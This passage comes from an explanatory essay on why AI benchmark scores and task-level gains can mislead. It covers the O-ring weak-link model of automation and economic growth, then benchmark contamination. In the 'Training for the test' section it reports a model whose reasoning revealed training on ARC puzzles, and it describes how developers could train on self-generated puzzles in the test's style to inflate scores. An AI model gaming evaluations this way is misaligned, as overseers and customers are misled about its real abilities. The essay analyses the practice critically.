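The same arithmetic applies to the different parts of a job. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the quality of each task, from 0 to 1, instead of adding them up:

$$Y = V \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

*V* is the value of the output if every task is done perfectly. Because no *q* is above 1, the worst-done task limits the value of the whole output.

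Suppose a perfect report is worth $100 and requires five tasks. An AI does four of them at a quality of 0.99 and the other at 0.2, so multiplying the qualities makes its report worth about $19. Perfecting the four strong tasks would add only about $1, even if it produced several record benchmark scores. Raising the weak task to 0.9 would make the report worth about $86. The value therefore stays low through years of progress on the other tasks and rises suddenly when the weak one improves.

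In the meantime, a person can do the weak task. If they do it at a quality of 0.95, the report would be worth $91. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study this case in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). When machines take over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest and do them better, so their pay may rise. Firms may also automate several tasks at once, so that automation jumps suddenly even if the machines improve smoothly. Exposure scores that add up tasks one by one will then overstate how many workers lose their jobs, much as Hinton overstated job losses among radiologists.

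Labour savings can come late for the same reason. Waymo saved nothing on drivers until it took the safety drivers out of its cars, however few mistakes the software made.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply weak links to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Even when machines do most tasks, the slow-improving tasks left to humans limit total output. The result depends on those tasks remaining slow to improve, and on past automation being a good guide to AI.

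Weak-link models fit mathematics and hacking badly because the best attempt determines the result in those fields. An AI with serious weaknesses can therefore still be very valuable or dangerous. Firms can also change a product to avoid a weak link, as Waymo does by choosing where to pick up passengers. In 2025, customers were paying billions for help with parts of jobs, well before AI could complete many whole projects.

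### Training for the test

Some benchmark scores are high because the model was trained on the questions or very similar ones. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, they presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. They took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, though they couldn't tell how much that had helped or whether Google had intended it.

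Keeping the test questions secret doesn't fully prevent developers from training models for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones would differ much from those the model had trained on. The model would have learned a real skill, but a narrower one than the test was meant to measure.

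Very small systems show how narrow that skill can be. Chollet and colleagues report that a network with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 45% on the first ARC, nine times GPT-4o's score, even though it can't hold a conversation. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes how many separate design and training choices brought an open model to 87% on the second version's public leaderboard. This approach is fair in a competition, but it is less useful to a customer with a different problem.

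*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a related fault in a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which would be unlikely if scores came mostly from shortcuts such as memorised answers. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that a single common factor explained about 80% of the variation. They could also predict how well models would do as agents from their scores on simple benchmarks, which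 should not be possible if those scores reflected only unrelated memorised answers.

The common factor is good evidence that benchmarks measure something broader than practice on each test, but it doesn't show that the ability extends to all work. Developers train larger models on more data of every kind, including popular benchmarks, and that alone would make scores rise together. Nearly all the tests in such comparisons are also digital and have definite answers, so a factor that is strong among them could still be a poor predictor of performance at cooking or party planning. An unusually high score on one benchmark should therefore count for less than an improvement across many, especially if some of them are too new for anyone to have trained on.
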